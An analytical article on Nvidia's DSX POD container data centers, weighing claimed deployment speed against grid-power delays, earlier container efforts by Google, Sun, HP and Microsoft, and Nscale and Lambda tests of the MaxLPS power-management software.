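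The conventional total may also be too high. Builders can install the first racks before the whole campus is complete, as they did at Abilene. Suppose the grid connection takes 36 months and the hall is ready after 24. The owner can install racks, cables and pipes while waiting for power, leaving only the final powered tests until the connection is live. If those tests take two months, the conventional project finishes at 38 months and the container project at 36.5, a saving of 4%.

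Working ahead in this way leaves expensive processors idle. An owner who writes off GPUs over five years loses a fifth of their purchase price for every year they spend waiting for power. Most owners would therefore rather order the computers late. Containers could help, because the owner can prepare the yard first and commit to a chip generation closer to when power arrives. But a finished container in storage loses value as fast as a rack in a hall without power, so the factory should finish it shortly before the site is ready.

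The container could save more than 5.5 months on a site where power would be ready before a large computing hall, because a container yard needs foundations but no such hall. In an invented example, power is available after 12 months, a hall takes 18 months to build, and a yard takes eight. The conventional project waits for the hall, then needs six months for assembly, and finishes at 24 months. The container project waits only for the power, then needs half a month, and finishes at 12.5. It saves 11.5 months, or 48%, and six of those months come from leaving out the building. Nvidia doesn't count this benefit in its claim, though on a site with power on the way it could save more time than the faster assembly.

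### Is power the real bottleneck?

If a data center in London or Frankfurt has to wait years for electricity, using DSX POD to cut assembly from six months to two weeks does little to bring it online sooner. Nvidia partly acknowledges this constraint. At the Berlin conference, it promoted the wider DSX platform to Europeans as a way to add AI capacity within limits on power and cooling, EconoTimes reported. The same article cites an Associated Press estimate that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States roughly 75%. Faster assembly alone won't close that gap if new sites can't get power.

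Newer hardware makes the shortage worse because each processor needs more power. Nscale's first five sites had a combined capacity of 55 megawatts for about 25,000 accelerators, according to ServerNews, or 2.2 kilowatts each. A Vera Rubin rack at Nvidia's 330-kilowatt rating needs about 4.6 kilowatts per GPU. The Rubin GPU is no less efficient, since it does far more work, but 25,000 of them need roughly 115 megawatts instead of 55.

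Fast assembly still matters when power is scarce, because assembly time adds to the wait for power unless the owner overlaps the two. If an owner waits three years for a 100-megawatt connection and then spends six months installing equipment, much of that connection sits unused for half a year, and the owner may be paying for it. The shortage makes each month of access to electricity more valuable, and so makes slow assembly more expensive.

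Utilities also tend to deliver power in stages. A utility may offer 10 megawatts now and another 40 when it finishes a new line. Ten megawatts could supply the racks in four containers at Nvidia's rating, with a little left over for pumps and fans. The owner could start those four and order more for later, without building a hall sized for the full 50 megawatts. Conventional builders can also work in phases, but usually larger ones.

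Some owners avoid the queue by generating their own electricity, as xAI did at first in Memphis. *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026) describes a much larger example, Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia, which is due to start operating on its own gas-fired power in late 2027. Such a site could move from the bottom of the table toward the middle, although gas turbines also have long waiting lists. Owners who agree to use less power when the grid is under strain may also get connected sooner.

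The objection is right about most new sites in crowded markets, where containers would shorten the time to completion by a few percent. It is much weaker for sites that already have power. The number of these sites matters more for DSX POD, and it will change as companies use them up. Many have probably been taken already, because the best sites for a fast deployment are also the easiest for a conventional builder to use, as Memphis showed.

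### What an earlier start is worth

At Huang's estimate of $40 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt site would bring in $4 billion a year. Starting 5.5 months earlier would add about $1.8 billion to its total revenue by any given date.

Nscale's contracts imply a lower figure. ServerNews reports that its active and future agreements are worth $105.8 billion and cover about 461,000 accelerators, or roughly $230,000 per accelerator over the life of the contract. Assuming an average contract of five years, that is $46,000 a year. At that rate, the 21,672 GPUs in the 43 containers on a 100-megawatt site would earn about $1 billion a year, or around $460 million in 5.5 months. A gap between the two estimates is to be expected, because Nscale rents out computers, many of them older than Vera Rubin, while Huang was estimating what a whole AI data center could bring in.

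Even the lower figure overstates the gain for a company whose fixed-length contracts start when the service does, since a delay only postpones the payments. The operator's loss is the cost of financing the site during the delay. At Huang's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt site costs $5 billion, and 5.5 months of interest at an annual rate of 10% is about $230 million. Containers would save only part of this, since the owner or the partner also has to finance the processors while they are in the factory.

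A missed deadline can cost far more than the interest. In August 2026 Nscale agreed to supply Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, with about $45 billion of computing at Monarch. According to ServerNews, Anthropic may gain the right to leave the agreement without further obligations if Nscale fails to deliver on time, even because of supply chain problems. An operator in that position may value a reliable date more than an early one. Nvidia also promotes DSX POD as more predictable than a conventional build. That claim takes longer to check than the 14-day claim, because one fast deployment could show that two weeks is possible, but buyers will need records of many deployments to know how often containers arrive and start on schedule.

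## What happened to earlier container data centers

Between 2005 and 2016, Google and Microsoft built data centers out of containers and then went back to buildings. Sun Microsystems and HP sold container data centers to other organizations in the same period. Their experience covers how technicians repair equipment inside a container and what owners do when newer hardware comes out, which the first DSX POD deliveries won't show for years.

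### Google and Sun

Google began building prototypes in 2003, when it still kept all its servers in other companies' data centers, and finished its first container hall in the fall of 2005. *Google Unveils Its Container Data Center* (Miller, 2009) describes a 10-megawatt facility with 45 containers, each of which could hold 1,160 servers and used 250 kilowatts. Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's data centers, said the water couplings had been a big worry because nobody knew how they would perform, but they worked "pretty well". Google didn't show the hall publicly until 2009. By then it had moved away from containers, according to *A Glimpse Inside Google's Data Centers* (Miller, 2012). Its later buildings still cooled air close to the racks.

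Sun announced its container, Project Blackbox, in October 2006 and began selling it in January 2008 at a base price of $559,000, eWeek reported. SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, had already installed an early unit, which Boeheim (2007) describes in *Thinking Inside the Box*. SLAC needed about 250 more servers, but its computer building had run short of power and cooling, and adding power would have taken one to two years. Sun installed 252 servers in a container at its plant in Oregon, tested them and shipped the unit by truck.

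The container arrived at SLAC on 14 July 2007. The chiller and power equipment came 16 days later, and crews finished the connections in early September. SLAC powered up the container on 17 September and opened it to users on 25 September, 73 days after it arrived. Only eight of those days came after the container was first powered up, and part of that time was spent changing network addresses. Nvidia's 14 days apply only if the site is ready when the container arrives, and SLAC's wasn't.

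About half the power cords had shaken loose on the truck. Nobody noticed until startup day, two months later, because the racks hadn't been pulled out and checked. The cords were easy to fix, but a loose coolant fitting would be more serious.

The project took about six months, and Boeheim thought a second unit might take three. The container's servers drew about 70 kilowatts, a thirtieth of Nvidia's rating for seven Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, so the project is much better evidence for Nvidia's general argument than for the number.

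Sun's other buyers mostly took one or two units. InternetNews' *Sun Finds Takers For Rebranded 'Blackbox'* lists a Belgian gearbox maker, a Russian mobile operator and a Dutch teaching hospital alongside Stanford, which runs SLAC. UC San Diego's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008) describes a crane lowering two containers onto a slab that already had power, water and data connections. The Internet Archive moved its collection into a Sun container in March 2009, according to Wikipedia's *Sun Modular Datacenter*. Oracle bought Sun in 2010, and it is unclear what happened to the product after that.

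### HP and Microsoft

HP entered the market in 2008 with a 40-foot container for more than 3,500 computers. In its launch text, carried by Thomasnet, HP promised to ship the container within six weeks of an order. In eWeek's *HP Takes Its Mobile Data Center Out for a Spin*, an HP director compared that with 12 to 24 months for a conventional building. The comparison favored the container because the six weeks covered only the time until it left the factory. HP later sold a 20-foot version with 10 racks for about $600,000, not including computers, and eWeek's *HP Introduces 10-Rack Portable Data Center* reports that deliveries began in November 2009. In 2011, HP launched a larger model, the EcoPOD, and promised to deploy it in 12 weeks, according to Silicon UK's *HP Launches Containerised, Green ‘EcoPOD’* (2011).

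HP's line seems to have lasted longest. HPE, which took over HP's data center business in 2015, used the same product name for the modules that house Isambard-AI in Bristol. This liquid-cooled supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, and it shows that modules can house dense, liquid-cooled AI computers. Its schedule isn't a test of the 14-day figure, because the 20 months between Britain's funding announcement in November 2023 and the full machine's opening in July 2025 include site work and the wait for chips.

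Microsoft went furthest, opening a $500 million Chicago data center in 2009 with 12 containers on the lower floor and room for 112, which would have held 224,000 servers. Data Center Knowledge reported that as few as four workers could float a 60-ton double stack into place on cushions of compressed air, and that workers had a new container connected to water, power and the network within eight hours. Gauthier's *Microsoft Cloud-Scale Data Center designs*, Microsoft's own account, gives a slightly more cautious "as fast as one day".

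From about 2010 Microsoft also deployed outdoor modules called ITPACs in Quincy, Washington, and Boydton, Virginia. It specified the power, computing capacity and connection points, and let manufacturers design the rest. By 2016 it had stopped using them for new capacity.

The advertised times sound alike but start and stop at different points:

| Container | Power per unit | Time | What the time covers |
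|---|---|---|---|
| Sun at SLAC, 2007 | 200 kW | 73 days, recorded | Arrival to useful work, site unfinished |
| Microsoft Chicago, 2009 | About 500 kW | 8 hours, reported | Arrival to connection, site ready |
| HP EcoPOD, 2011 | Up to 1.3 MW | 12 weeks, promised | Deployment |
| DSX POD, planned for 2027 | About 2.3 MW | 14 days, projected | Arrival to first tokens, site ready |

The half-megawatt figure for Chicago comes from Perspectives' *Microsoft Chicago is Live*. Chicago is the closest precedent for a prepared site, and it suggests that one container could be physically connected in two weeks. It offers little evidence about commissioning, because Microsoft's servers were interchangeable and worked separately, so a few bad cables didn't hold up the rest.

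### Why the large operators went back to buildings

The best-documented reason Microsoft moved away from containers is that it was growing too fast. Kushagra Vaid, who managed its hardware infrastructure, told Sverdlik (2016), in *Microsoft Moves Away from Data Center Containers*, that Microsoft had to rent space in other companies' data centers as well as build its own to expand its cloud quickly. It wanted one design for both, but ITPACs were only for the ones it built. Microsoft also couldn't manufacture the enclosures fast enough to keep up with its cloud's growth, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Reveals New Generation 5 Data Center Design*.

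Microsoft's containers each went in quickly, but its program as a whole was too slow, which is an awkward precedent for a product sold on speed. Nvidia hopes to avoid such delays by having several partners build to one design, but Microsoft also had more than one supplier. A company that rents finished halls would still need a landlord with a suitable yard.

Containers had also lost their advantage in efficiency. Early ones wasted less energy than ordinary halls because they kept hot and cold air apart and distributed power more directly. Vaid said Microsoft realized that it could do the same in a rented hall. Its next design was a building that was expected to use at most 10% more power than its computers alone, compared with 10% to 20% more for the ITPACs.

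**Service access.** The usual complaint about containers is that they are cramped, and SLAC's experience supports it. Repairs required two people, in case one got hurt or trapped, and SLAC put a telephone inside. Technicians had to open heavy doors at both ends, remove a pin and four bolts, then jack up the rack and roll it into the aisle. Boeheim called this "somewhat cumbersome" but acceptable where other servers could take over the work. SLAC let failures accumulate so it could repair several at once.

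Microsoft largely avoided the problem by not making repairs. The idea goes back to *An Architecture for Modular Data Centers* (2007), which James Hamilton wrote while working at Microsoft. The paper proposed a sealed container of a thousand or more servers that nobody would open for about three years. If 50 of 1,000 servers failed, the container would still have 95% of its capacity. The supplier would eventually take the container back and refill it. Microsoft adopted a version of this for its ITPACs. In The Next Platform's *A Rare Tour Of Microsoft’s Hyperscale Datacenters*, Rick Bakken, who led the 2016 tour of Quincy, said the company installed spare servers, turned off servers that broke and waited for the next replacement cycle.

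That policy would be very expensive for a DSX POD. Hamilton's servers cost $1,000 to $3,000 each, so 50 dead ones were worth at most $150,000. Losing 5% of a container with 504 GPUs would idle about 25 of them. At Huang's rough price of $50 billion per gigawatt, those GPUs and their share of the site would be worth nearly $6 million. The racks are also less tolerant of failure, because their GPUs work as one machine. Owners will therefore want technicians inside regularly. The technicians can't roll a 4,000-pound rack full of coolant into the aisle as SLAC did, so they must be able to reach everything with the rack in place.

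Microsoft could also tolerate losing a whole container. In Chicago it left out backup generators for the container floor and relied on software to move work elsewhere. Gauthier says this worked when lightning cut the power in 2011. A company serving AI models to many users could do something similar, but a training run that spans every container would have to stop if one failed.

Snow blew through the open sides of Microsoft's first ITPAC building in Quincy on the day it started up. Microsoft added screens and later put ITPACs outdoors on concrete with no building, so it evidently didn't consider weather a reason to give them up. Outdoor repairs are still unpleasant, and opening a container in rain or dust is riskier than opening a rack in a hall, but a better entrance can solve much of that.

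**Replacing the hardware.** One of Quincy's older halls, by comparison, had outlasted several generations of computers by 2016. DatacenterDynamics found that the hall, built for 18 rows of equipment and 2.5 megawatts, was more than half empty but drew the same power, because newer servers did more work in less space. A journalist's account of the same tour, reposted as epathusa's *Microsoft's cloud data centers* (2016), gives easier replacement of servers as one reason Microsoft returned to racks. This was probably a secondary reason, since the other accounts of the decision emphasize growth.

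Microsoft and Facebook still had much of the work done in factories. Microsoft's new halls had bare concrete floors so that workers could roll in racks already filled with pre-tested servers, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Latest Microsoft Data Center Design Gets Close to Unity PUE*. Facebook prefabricated the building itself. Its second data center in Luleå, Sweden, used about 250 modules, DatacenterDynamics reported, with walls and frames shipped flat so trucks didn't carry empty space. Facebook expected to build it in roughly half its usual time, according to Building Design+Construction's *Facebook’s prefab data center concept aims to slash construction time in half*. Factory-built parts gave these companies much of the speed of a container and let them arrange the hall as they liked.

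### Current modular products

Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) still offer container data centers, but for a different purpose from DSX POD. Chang (2026), in *Nvidia DSX POD targets AI factories*, places both companies' modules at the "edge", meaning close to where people use the data and often far from a large data center. Microsoft introduced its Azure Modular Datacenter in 2020 for places such as military posts, mining sites and disaster areas. AWS announced its version in 2023 for the US Department of Defense. These containers run ordinary cloud services where there is no suitable building, while DSX POD is meant for customers who want dozens or hundreds of containers in one place.

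Microsoft houses its own large AI systems in buildings. Neowin's *Microsoft reveals the architecture powering its new Azure AI superfactory* gives about 140 kilowatts per rack and 1.36 megawatts per row, so one DSX POD container would need more than one and a half times as much power as a row. The racks are closely related to the NVL72, and Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes each as a single giant accelerator. Dense, liquid-cooled racks therefore don't require containers, at least for a company that can afford its own large construction program.

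Vertiv and Schneider Electric, another maker of power and cooling equipment, are more direct competitors. In 2024 Vertiv introduced MegaMod CoolChip, a prefabricated, liquid-cooled data center that it said could cut deployment time by up to half. Schneider followed in 2025 with a prefabricated pod for AI racks, designed for a megawatt or more. Like Nvidia's figures, both come from the manufacturers, and neither shows how long a finished project took.

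The main difference is who chooses the computers. Vertiv and Schneider supply empty modules, which customers can fill with machines from various companies, as HP's customers could. A DSX POD partner can test the whole system before shipping it, which nobody can do with an empty module. But the DSX POD design commits the customer to one supplier and one generation of chips before the container leaves the factory.

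### Will later racks fit?

Factory assembly saves more on-site work now than it did in 2009. Microsoft could then roll an air-cooled rack off a truck, plug it in and be nearly finished, but an NVL72 also needs plumbing for liquid cooling. Prefabricated pipework in an ordinary hall saves some of that work, though workers still have to make and test the last joints on site.

AI hardware, however, has a short life. Nvidia releases new systems roughly every year, while a building or a grid connection lasts for decades. Nvidia describes DSX POD as aligned with its Vera Rubin platform and promises standardized container interfaces, but it has not publicly committed to making the container compatible with later racks.

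Refitting a container for Kyber, the denser rack planned for a later generation, would leave four of its seven rack positions empty. Nvidia said in 2025 that a Kyber rack would draw about 600 kilowatts, so a 2.3-megawatt supply could run three, with about half a megawatt unused. The container's 800-volt input would help, because Nvidia is designing Kyber for that voltage. The cooling would be harder to adapt. At Nvidia's guideline of 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt, each rack would need 900 liters a minute instead of 495. The total flow would be sufficient for three racks, but the branch pipes and couplings might be too small. If so, technicians would have to replace them inside the narrow container or send it back to the factory.

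Replacing the whole container may make more sense. HP's empty 20-foot shell cost about $600,000 in 2010. Even if a modern one costs several times as much, that is a small fraction of the price of the computers inside. An owner could lift out the old container, as Hamilton proposed, and connect a new one to the same foundation, pipes and power supply. The container's fixed layout would then be an advantage, since nobody would need to rebuild a hall around the new racks. But this works only if Nvidia keeps the connections in the same places and the next container stays within the yard's limits on weight, power and cooling. A buyer planning to keep a site for 20 years should ask Nvidia to commit to the connection layout before building the foundation.

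## Tests of the power-saving software

Two cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, have tested DSX MaxLPS, the software behind Nvidia's claim of up to 30% less power, although the first DSX POD containers have not yet arrived. Both companies got more AI output from a fixed power budget. Neither tested the 30% claim, and in Nscale's test the computers used about 20% more electricity than before.

### Why reserved power goes unused

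A data center has to be able to supply whatever power its racks might draw, or its circuit breakers will trip. Operators have usually reserved each rack's maximum power, as if every rack could reach its maximum at once. This practice, called static provisioning, is safe, but the reserved power that one rack isn't using can't go to another.

AI racks draw less than their maximum power much of the time. When a GPU answers a request, it first reads the whole prompt, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. It then produces the answer one token at a time, and those circuits spend much of this phase waiting for data from memory. Training alternates between heavy calculation and pauses in which the GPUs exchange results or save their progress.

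In a technical post from August 2026, Nvidia gives the example of a site with 540 kilowatts for its racks, enough for four if each reserves 135 kilowatts. With this static provisioning, 170 kilowatts go unused. The four racks average about 93 kilowatts each, so a fifth would bring the total to about 463. But five racks peaking together could draw 675 kilowatts, so the operator can't safely add the fifth without a way to limit their combined draw.

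Nvidia's name for its solution stands for "Maximum Land Power Shell", after the land, electricity and building that limit a site's size. The software can recover only part of the power a site loses. In another example from the same post, 40 megawatts of a 100-megawatt connection don't go to AI work. Cooling and other site equipment use 20, the racks lose 10, and 10 are wasted while the computers recover from failures, restart or save their progress. Shifting power between racks helps use the part of the other 60 that would otherwise go unused.

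### How the software moves power

The operator first gives the software a map of the site's electrical system, from the grid connection down to each rack, server and GPU, with the power limit at each level. The software can't control some equipment, such as the switch trays in a rack, so the operator enters it as a fixed load. The operator then sorts the servers into groups and gives each group a power budget.

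From then on, the software repeats a short cycle. It reads how much power each GPU is drawing, lowers the limits of GPUs that aren't using their share and raises the limits of those that could use more. Nvidia's *Inference power pilot*, a guide for customers who want to test the software, includes a sample log. In it, a GPU that can draw up to 1,200 watts is drawing 843. The software sets its limit at 985 watts, which leaves the GPU room to speed up and frees 215 watts for others. A small management computer in the server applies the new limit. The cycle in the sample takes six seconds, most of which is a pause before the next reading.

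The software monitors power readings and also keeps the sum of the GPUs' power limits within the group's budget, so the group should stay within budget even if every GPU reaches its limit at once. A GPU that needs more power than its limit allows has to run slower until the software can give it more in a later cycle.

A GPU can change its power draw in milliseconds, so six seconds is a long time. Nvidia leaves millisecond spikes to the hardware and the site's electrical protection, and promises only a "best-effort" response from the software in a power emergency. The circuit breakers are still the last defense, and would protect the wiring but stop the computing work.

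Lower limits can also make GPUs more efficient. In a simple model of a chip, power is proportional to clock speed times voltage squared, and the voltage can fall roughly in line with the speed. Power then varies with the cube of the speed, so a chip running 10% slower uses 27% less power. Real chips save less, because some of their power draw doesn't depend on speed. Still, this effect can let a large number of slightly slowed GPUs produce more per kilowatt than a smaller number at full speed. MaxLPS includes ready-made settings that use it for training, inference (running a finished model) and other kinds of work.

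An operator can get some of that benefit without shifting any power, by setting the same fixed, lower limit for every GPU. Nvidia already offers such a setting, called MaxQ. A fair test of MaxLPS should therefore compare it with a well-chosen fixed limit as well as with reserving the maximum.

Nvidia offers the power-shifting program as a developer preview and says customers shouldn't use it in production except as part of an authorized collaboration. Anyone buying one of the first containers for early 2027 may want to ask whether a production version will be ready by then.

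### What the 30% and 40% claims mean

Nvidia's two main claims for MaxLPS are that it lets a data center produce the same number of tokens with up to 30% less power and fit up to 40% more GPUs within the same power limit.

The 40% and 30% figures may describe the same result. If 40% more GPUs share the same power, each gets 1/1.4 as much as before, or about 29% less. If each GPU still produces as many tokens, the site reserves about 29% less power per token. On this reading, "up to 30% less power" refers to provisioned power, and the electricity the machines use might hardly change.

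Nvidia's test results fit this reading. Nvidia says MaxLPS cut the power provisioned for a GB200 NVL72 rack (the generation before last) from 125 to 90 kilowatts without reducing its output. For a Vera Rubin NVL72, the figure fell from 136 to 101 kilowatts. These cuts of 28% and 26% allow 39% and 35% more racks within the same provisioned power. If a rack was already drawing less than 90 kilowatts on average, reserving 90 for it instead of 125 wouldn't lower the electricity bill.

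Nvidia also reports that performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 on Vera Rubin. Dividing 136 by 101 gives 1.35, so that figure may also be based on provisioned power. For the GB200, the reported factor is about 1.5, which is more than the cut in provisioned power can explain, so some of the gain must have come from higher output or lower actual power use.

The Vera Rubin baseline of 136 kilowatts is surprisingly low. In its overview of MaxLPS, Nvidia uses 227 kilowatts as the rack's maximum for planning, and the cabinet rating is 330 kilowatts. The 136 kilowatts may cover only part of the rack, or the rack may already have been on a reduced power setting when the test began. Buyers would need to know which to interpret the percentage saving.

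The measured 35% is also below the 40% that Nvidia projects for Vera Rubin. The projection includes better power planning for the whole site, and Nvidia says reaching it requires a site that can cool the racks with 45°C liquid, which reduces the power used for cooling. Reaching it also depends on the type of work, because training usually keeps GPUs closer to their maximum power than inference does and so leaves less power to share.

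Output may not rise as much as the number of GPUs. Nvidia said at a September conference that a site combining Vera Rubin racks with its Groq 3 LPX racks, which hold accelerators for fast responses, could fit up to 40% more GPUs and produce up to 35% more tokens, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达展示DSX MaxLPS技术，AI工厂每兆瓦token吞吐量最高提升40%* (凤凰网, 2026). If both maximums apply to the same site, each GPU would produce about 4% fewer tokens than before.

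The customer also has to buy the additional GPUs. An owner who would otherwise wait years for a larger power connection may gladly do so, but one with power to spare has much less reason to. Nvidia benefits because the software lets it sell more processors to customers whose sites would otherwise lack the power to run them.

### Nscale's test in Iceland

Nscale ran its test at a data center in Keflavík, where Nscale has a cluster of 64 GB300 NVL72 racks, the generation just before Vera Rubin. It compared 140 GPUs under static provisioning with 192 GPUs under MaxLPS. Both setups had the same power budget. The first four rows below come from EconoTimes, and the last two follow from them:

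| | Static baseline | With MaxLPS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 140 | 192 | +37% |
| Provisioned power | 264.4 kW | 264.4 kW | None |
| Measured power | 166.2 kW | 198.9 kW | +20% |
| Tokens per second | 1,084,503 | 1,618,443 | +49.2% |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 7,746 | 8,429 | +9% |
| Tokens per second per measured kW | 6,525 | 8,137 | +25% |

The headline gain of 49.2% is correct for provisioned power. It is the useful figure for an operator whose grid connection is full, because it shows how much more the same connection can support. The gain per kilowatt used was about half as large, and is the better figure for estimating electricity bills or emissions.

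Energy use per token fell by 20%, from about 0.153 joules to 0.123. If the same ratio applied to a fixed amount of work, MaxLPS would save 20% of the electricity, not 30%. But both the amount and the kind of work changed in Nscale's test.

That change makes the 25% hard to interpret. Nscale used the larger fleet to run a third high-throughput instance, another copy of a service set up to produce as many tokens as possible. EconoTimes reports that output from each existing instance changed little. If all 52 additional GPUs served the new instance, they produced about 10,270 tokens a second each, a third more than the baseline average. The average rose because the new GPUs did work that yields more tokens, not because the software made the original GPUs noticeably faster.

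If the 52 GPUs had only matched the baseline average output per GPU, total output would have risen by 37%, in line with the number of GPUs. At the same measured power, output per kilowatt would have risen by about 15%. This correction is rough because a different workload would also draw different power, but it suggests that the choice of work accounts for a good part of the 25%.

It is also unclear how much the shifting of power contributed. The baseline GPUs drew an average of 1.19 kilowatts each, including their share of the other equipment in the measurement. At that rate, the larger fleet of 192 GPUs would have drawn 228 kilowatts, within the 264.4-kilowatt budget even without MaxLPS, but peaks in demand could have exceeded the budget. To guarantee that 192 GPUs never exceeded their supply, Nscale would have needed 363 kilowatts at the baseline's reservation of 1.89 kilowatts per GPU.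 MaxLPS let it run them with 264.4 kilowatts.

A fixed limit might have achieved much of the same result. Dividing the budget equally among 192 GPUs gives each 1.38 kilowatts, still well above the average draw. Busy GPUs would sometimes have hit that limit while others had power to spare, which MaxLPS is meant to avoid. Nscale would have needed a third run, with 192 GPUs under fixed lower limits, to find out how much this matters. The comparison in Nvidia's pilot guide has the same gap, and Nvidia acknowledges there that adding racks and switching on the software together doesn't isolate the effect of reallocating power.

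Some users waited longer for responses to begin. The 99th-percentile time to first token, which only one request in a hundred exceeds, rose 17%, from 15.7 seconds to about 18.4. The median and the 75th percentile stayed within 5% of the baseline. Nscale's result is well within the 50% increase in the 99th percentile that Nvidia's guide allows for a first trial. A company running a chat service might set a stricter limit, though even the original 15.7 seconds is a long wait for a chat user.

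Waiting times can worsen suddenly. The queue stays short while the GPUs can easily keep up with requests. If a power limit slows them until they can barely keep up, even small bursts of requests leave a backlog that takes a long time to clear. The risk is greatest when all the GPUs are busy at once, because none has spare power for the others to use. A service whose customers all log on at nine in the morning would therefore test the software harder than one with steady demand.

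The 192 GPUs are about 4% of the Keflavík cluster. A larger group may well do better, since thousands of GPUs doing unrelated work are less likely to peak at the same time. Even with MaxLPS, the test group used only 75% of its power budget on average, up from 63%, so there may be more to gain. But the software would have to set more limits in each cycle for a larger group.

Nvidia has a stake in Nscale's success. Huang said in September 2025 that Nvidia would invest £500 million in the company, whose total funding now exceeds $3.7 billion according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Nscale buys Nvidia's processors and gains from a reputation for using them well. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, and a company promoting power-saving software would not invent an increase in measured power. But outsiders have had little opportunity to check Nscale's performance. Nanos,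 Nishball and Patel, in *NScale*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that they couldn't get access to any of the company's GPUs, directly or through its partners.

### Lambda's test

Lambda, an American company that rents out GPUs, got a smaller gain. It ran 19 servers within the power budget of 16 at full power. Total throughput rose by about 24%, from roughly 4 million to 5 million tokens a second, and performance per watt rose by 23%, 凤凰网 reported.

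Lambda added 19% more servers, so each server produced about 4% more than before. If the 23% refers to measured power, total power use rose by only about 1% and energy per token fell by 19%, very close to Nscale's 20%. Nscale's baseline left more than a third of its power budget unused, and the larger fleet used some of it. Lambda's cluster seems to have produced more with about the same power as before. If the 23% refers to provisioned power, it is just the throughput gain with different rounding.

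The 19 servers filled five racks, about four to a rack. An NVL72 rack holds 18, so Lambda probably used ordinary eight-GPU servers, which MaxLPS also supports. This makes the test weaker evidence about Vera Rubin racks, but it suggests that the software is useful on more than one kind of machine. The two companies' token counts aren't comparable, because Lambda's "total" throughput probably includes input as well as output tokens.

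| Test | More GPUs or servers in the same budget | More tokens per second | More output per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale, GB300 NVL72 | 37% | 49% | 25%, measured power |
| Lambda, server type unclear | 19% | 24% | 23%, type of power unclear |
| Nvidia, GB200 NVL72 | 39% | Not given | About 50%, type of power unclear |
| Nvidia, Vera Rubin NVL72 | 35% | Not given | 30–40%, probably provisioned power |

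The largest gains per watt come from Nvidia's own tests. Lambda's results aren't fully independent either, because Nvidia has invested in the company. All four tests ran inference workloads, so they don't show how much power an operator could save while training a large model.

A simpler and more direct test of the 30% claim would be to run the same GPUs with the software off and then on. Nvidia's guide describes most of the necessary precautions. The total load, the model and the rules for abandoning slow requests must stay the same, and each run should last at least an hour, including 30 minutes of steady operation.

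### What this would mean for a yard of containers

Neither customer test used Vera Rubin racks, and none of the four results is for a DSX POD container. Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system* reports that Nscale has switched on its first Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, so newer results may come soon.

The software could greatly increase the number of containers a site can hold. At Nvidia's rating of 330 kilowatts per rack, 100 megawatts can power the racks in 43 containers, which hold 21,672 GPUs. But Nvidia said in August that MaxLPS and its other power-management methods would let an operator install 40,000 Rubin GPUs on 100 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. That many GPUs would fill about 79 containers.

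This increase of about 85% is much larger than the 40% claimed for MaxLPS because its starting point assumes that every rack always draws its cabinet rating, which nobody planning a real site would do. The 40,000-GPU figure works out to 180 kilowatts per rack, including cooling and all other site equipment. If all those racks ran at 227 kilowatts at once, they would need 126 megawatts from a 100-megawatt connection, so a site planned this way can't operate safely without enforced power limits. Tom's Hardware also assumes that the computing performance Nvidia quoted for the site is an estimate, not a measurement.

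The savings from MaxLPS would come in the substation and the grid connection, and the containers wouldn't get any smaller or cheaper. Nvidia tells designers to size the wiring and cooling near each rack for its maximum power, because any rack might need it, and to count on MaxLPS only when planning the whole site. A seven-rack container would still need its full 2.3-megawatt feed.

Nvidia also advises owners to build the space, cooling and network for the full number of GPUs at the start, even if they install some of them later. In a container yard, that means paying for foundations and pipes that may go unused for a while. An owner who begins with training might fill 50 positions and add the rest as the work shifts toward inference. Containers suit this plan because the owner can order the later ones when there is power for them.

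### Using less when the grid is short

DSX Flex lowers a site's power draw when the grid operator asks, whereas MaxLPS is meant to use all the power the site is allowed. The operator might ask during a heat wave, after a power plant fails or when prices jump. Software then slows or pauses work that can wait, such as a training run or a batch of documents to summarize, and keeps urgent services running. When the grid recovers, the software resumes the paused work. Emerald AI, an American company, has built both DSX Flex and MaxLPS into Conductor, its program for matching a data center's work to grid conditions.

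EconoTimes reports that in an early trial, DSX Flex cut a cluster's power draw by up to 40% during simulated grid events while critical work continued. The cluster used Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the same generation as Nscale's, according to 金融界's *英伟达宣布欧洲多家云服务商和基础设施企业正采用DSX AI工厂平台，冷却用水可降至近零* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Nvidia's announcement. 凤凰网 reported that Conductor has also responded to 200 grid signals without human intervention.

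In a simulated event, the software receives a request like one from a grid operator, but the grid isn't in trouble. This tests the system almost as well as a real event would, because the GPUs still slow down, a meter can record how far and how fast the power falls, and engineers can check whether urgent services suffered. They can also rehearse rare emergencies many times in a week.

A simulation is weaker evidence of how a commercial site would behave. The testers choose how much of the work can wait, and a cluster with plenty of such work can easily cut its power use by 40%. A site that mostly answers customers' questions can postpone less, and a real emergency may come when those customers are busiest. Pausing a training run once for 15 minutes is a nuisance, but pausing it every afternoon for a week could break a contract. In 2025, Emerald AI and its partners cut the power of a 256-GPU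 cluster in Phoenix by 25% for three hours. That cut is smaller than 40%, but a utility may find it more useful to know that the cluster could sustain it.

Nvidia and Emerald AI say this flexibility will help data centers connect to the grid sooner. Nvidia's *Efficiency at Scale* presents their joint design as a way to treat AI data centers as "flexible, intelligent grid assets". The reasoning is sound in principle, because utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. If a utility can supply 100 megawatts in most hours but only 60 on the worst days, an owner who needs 100 megawatts at all times has to wait for new lines or power plants, while one who can reliably drop by 40% could connect the whole site now.

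Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the U.S. grid could accept about 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption at the right times. But the estimate left out many local limits on transmission. Flexible power use can't help a site that has no line to it, or one whose local line is full all year.

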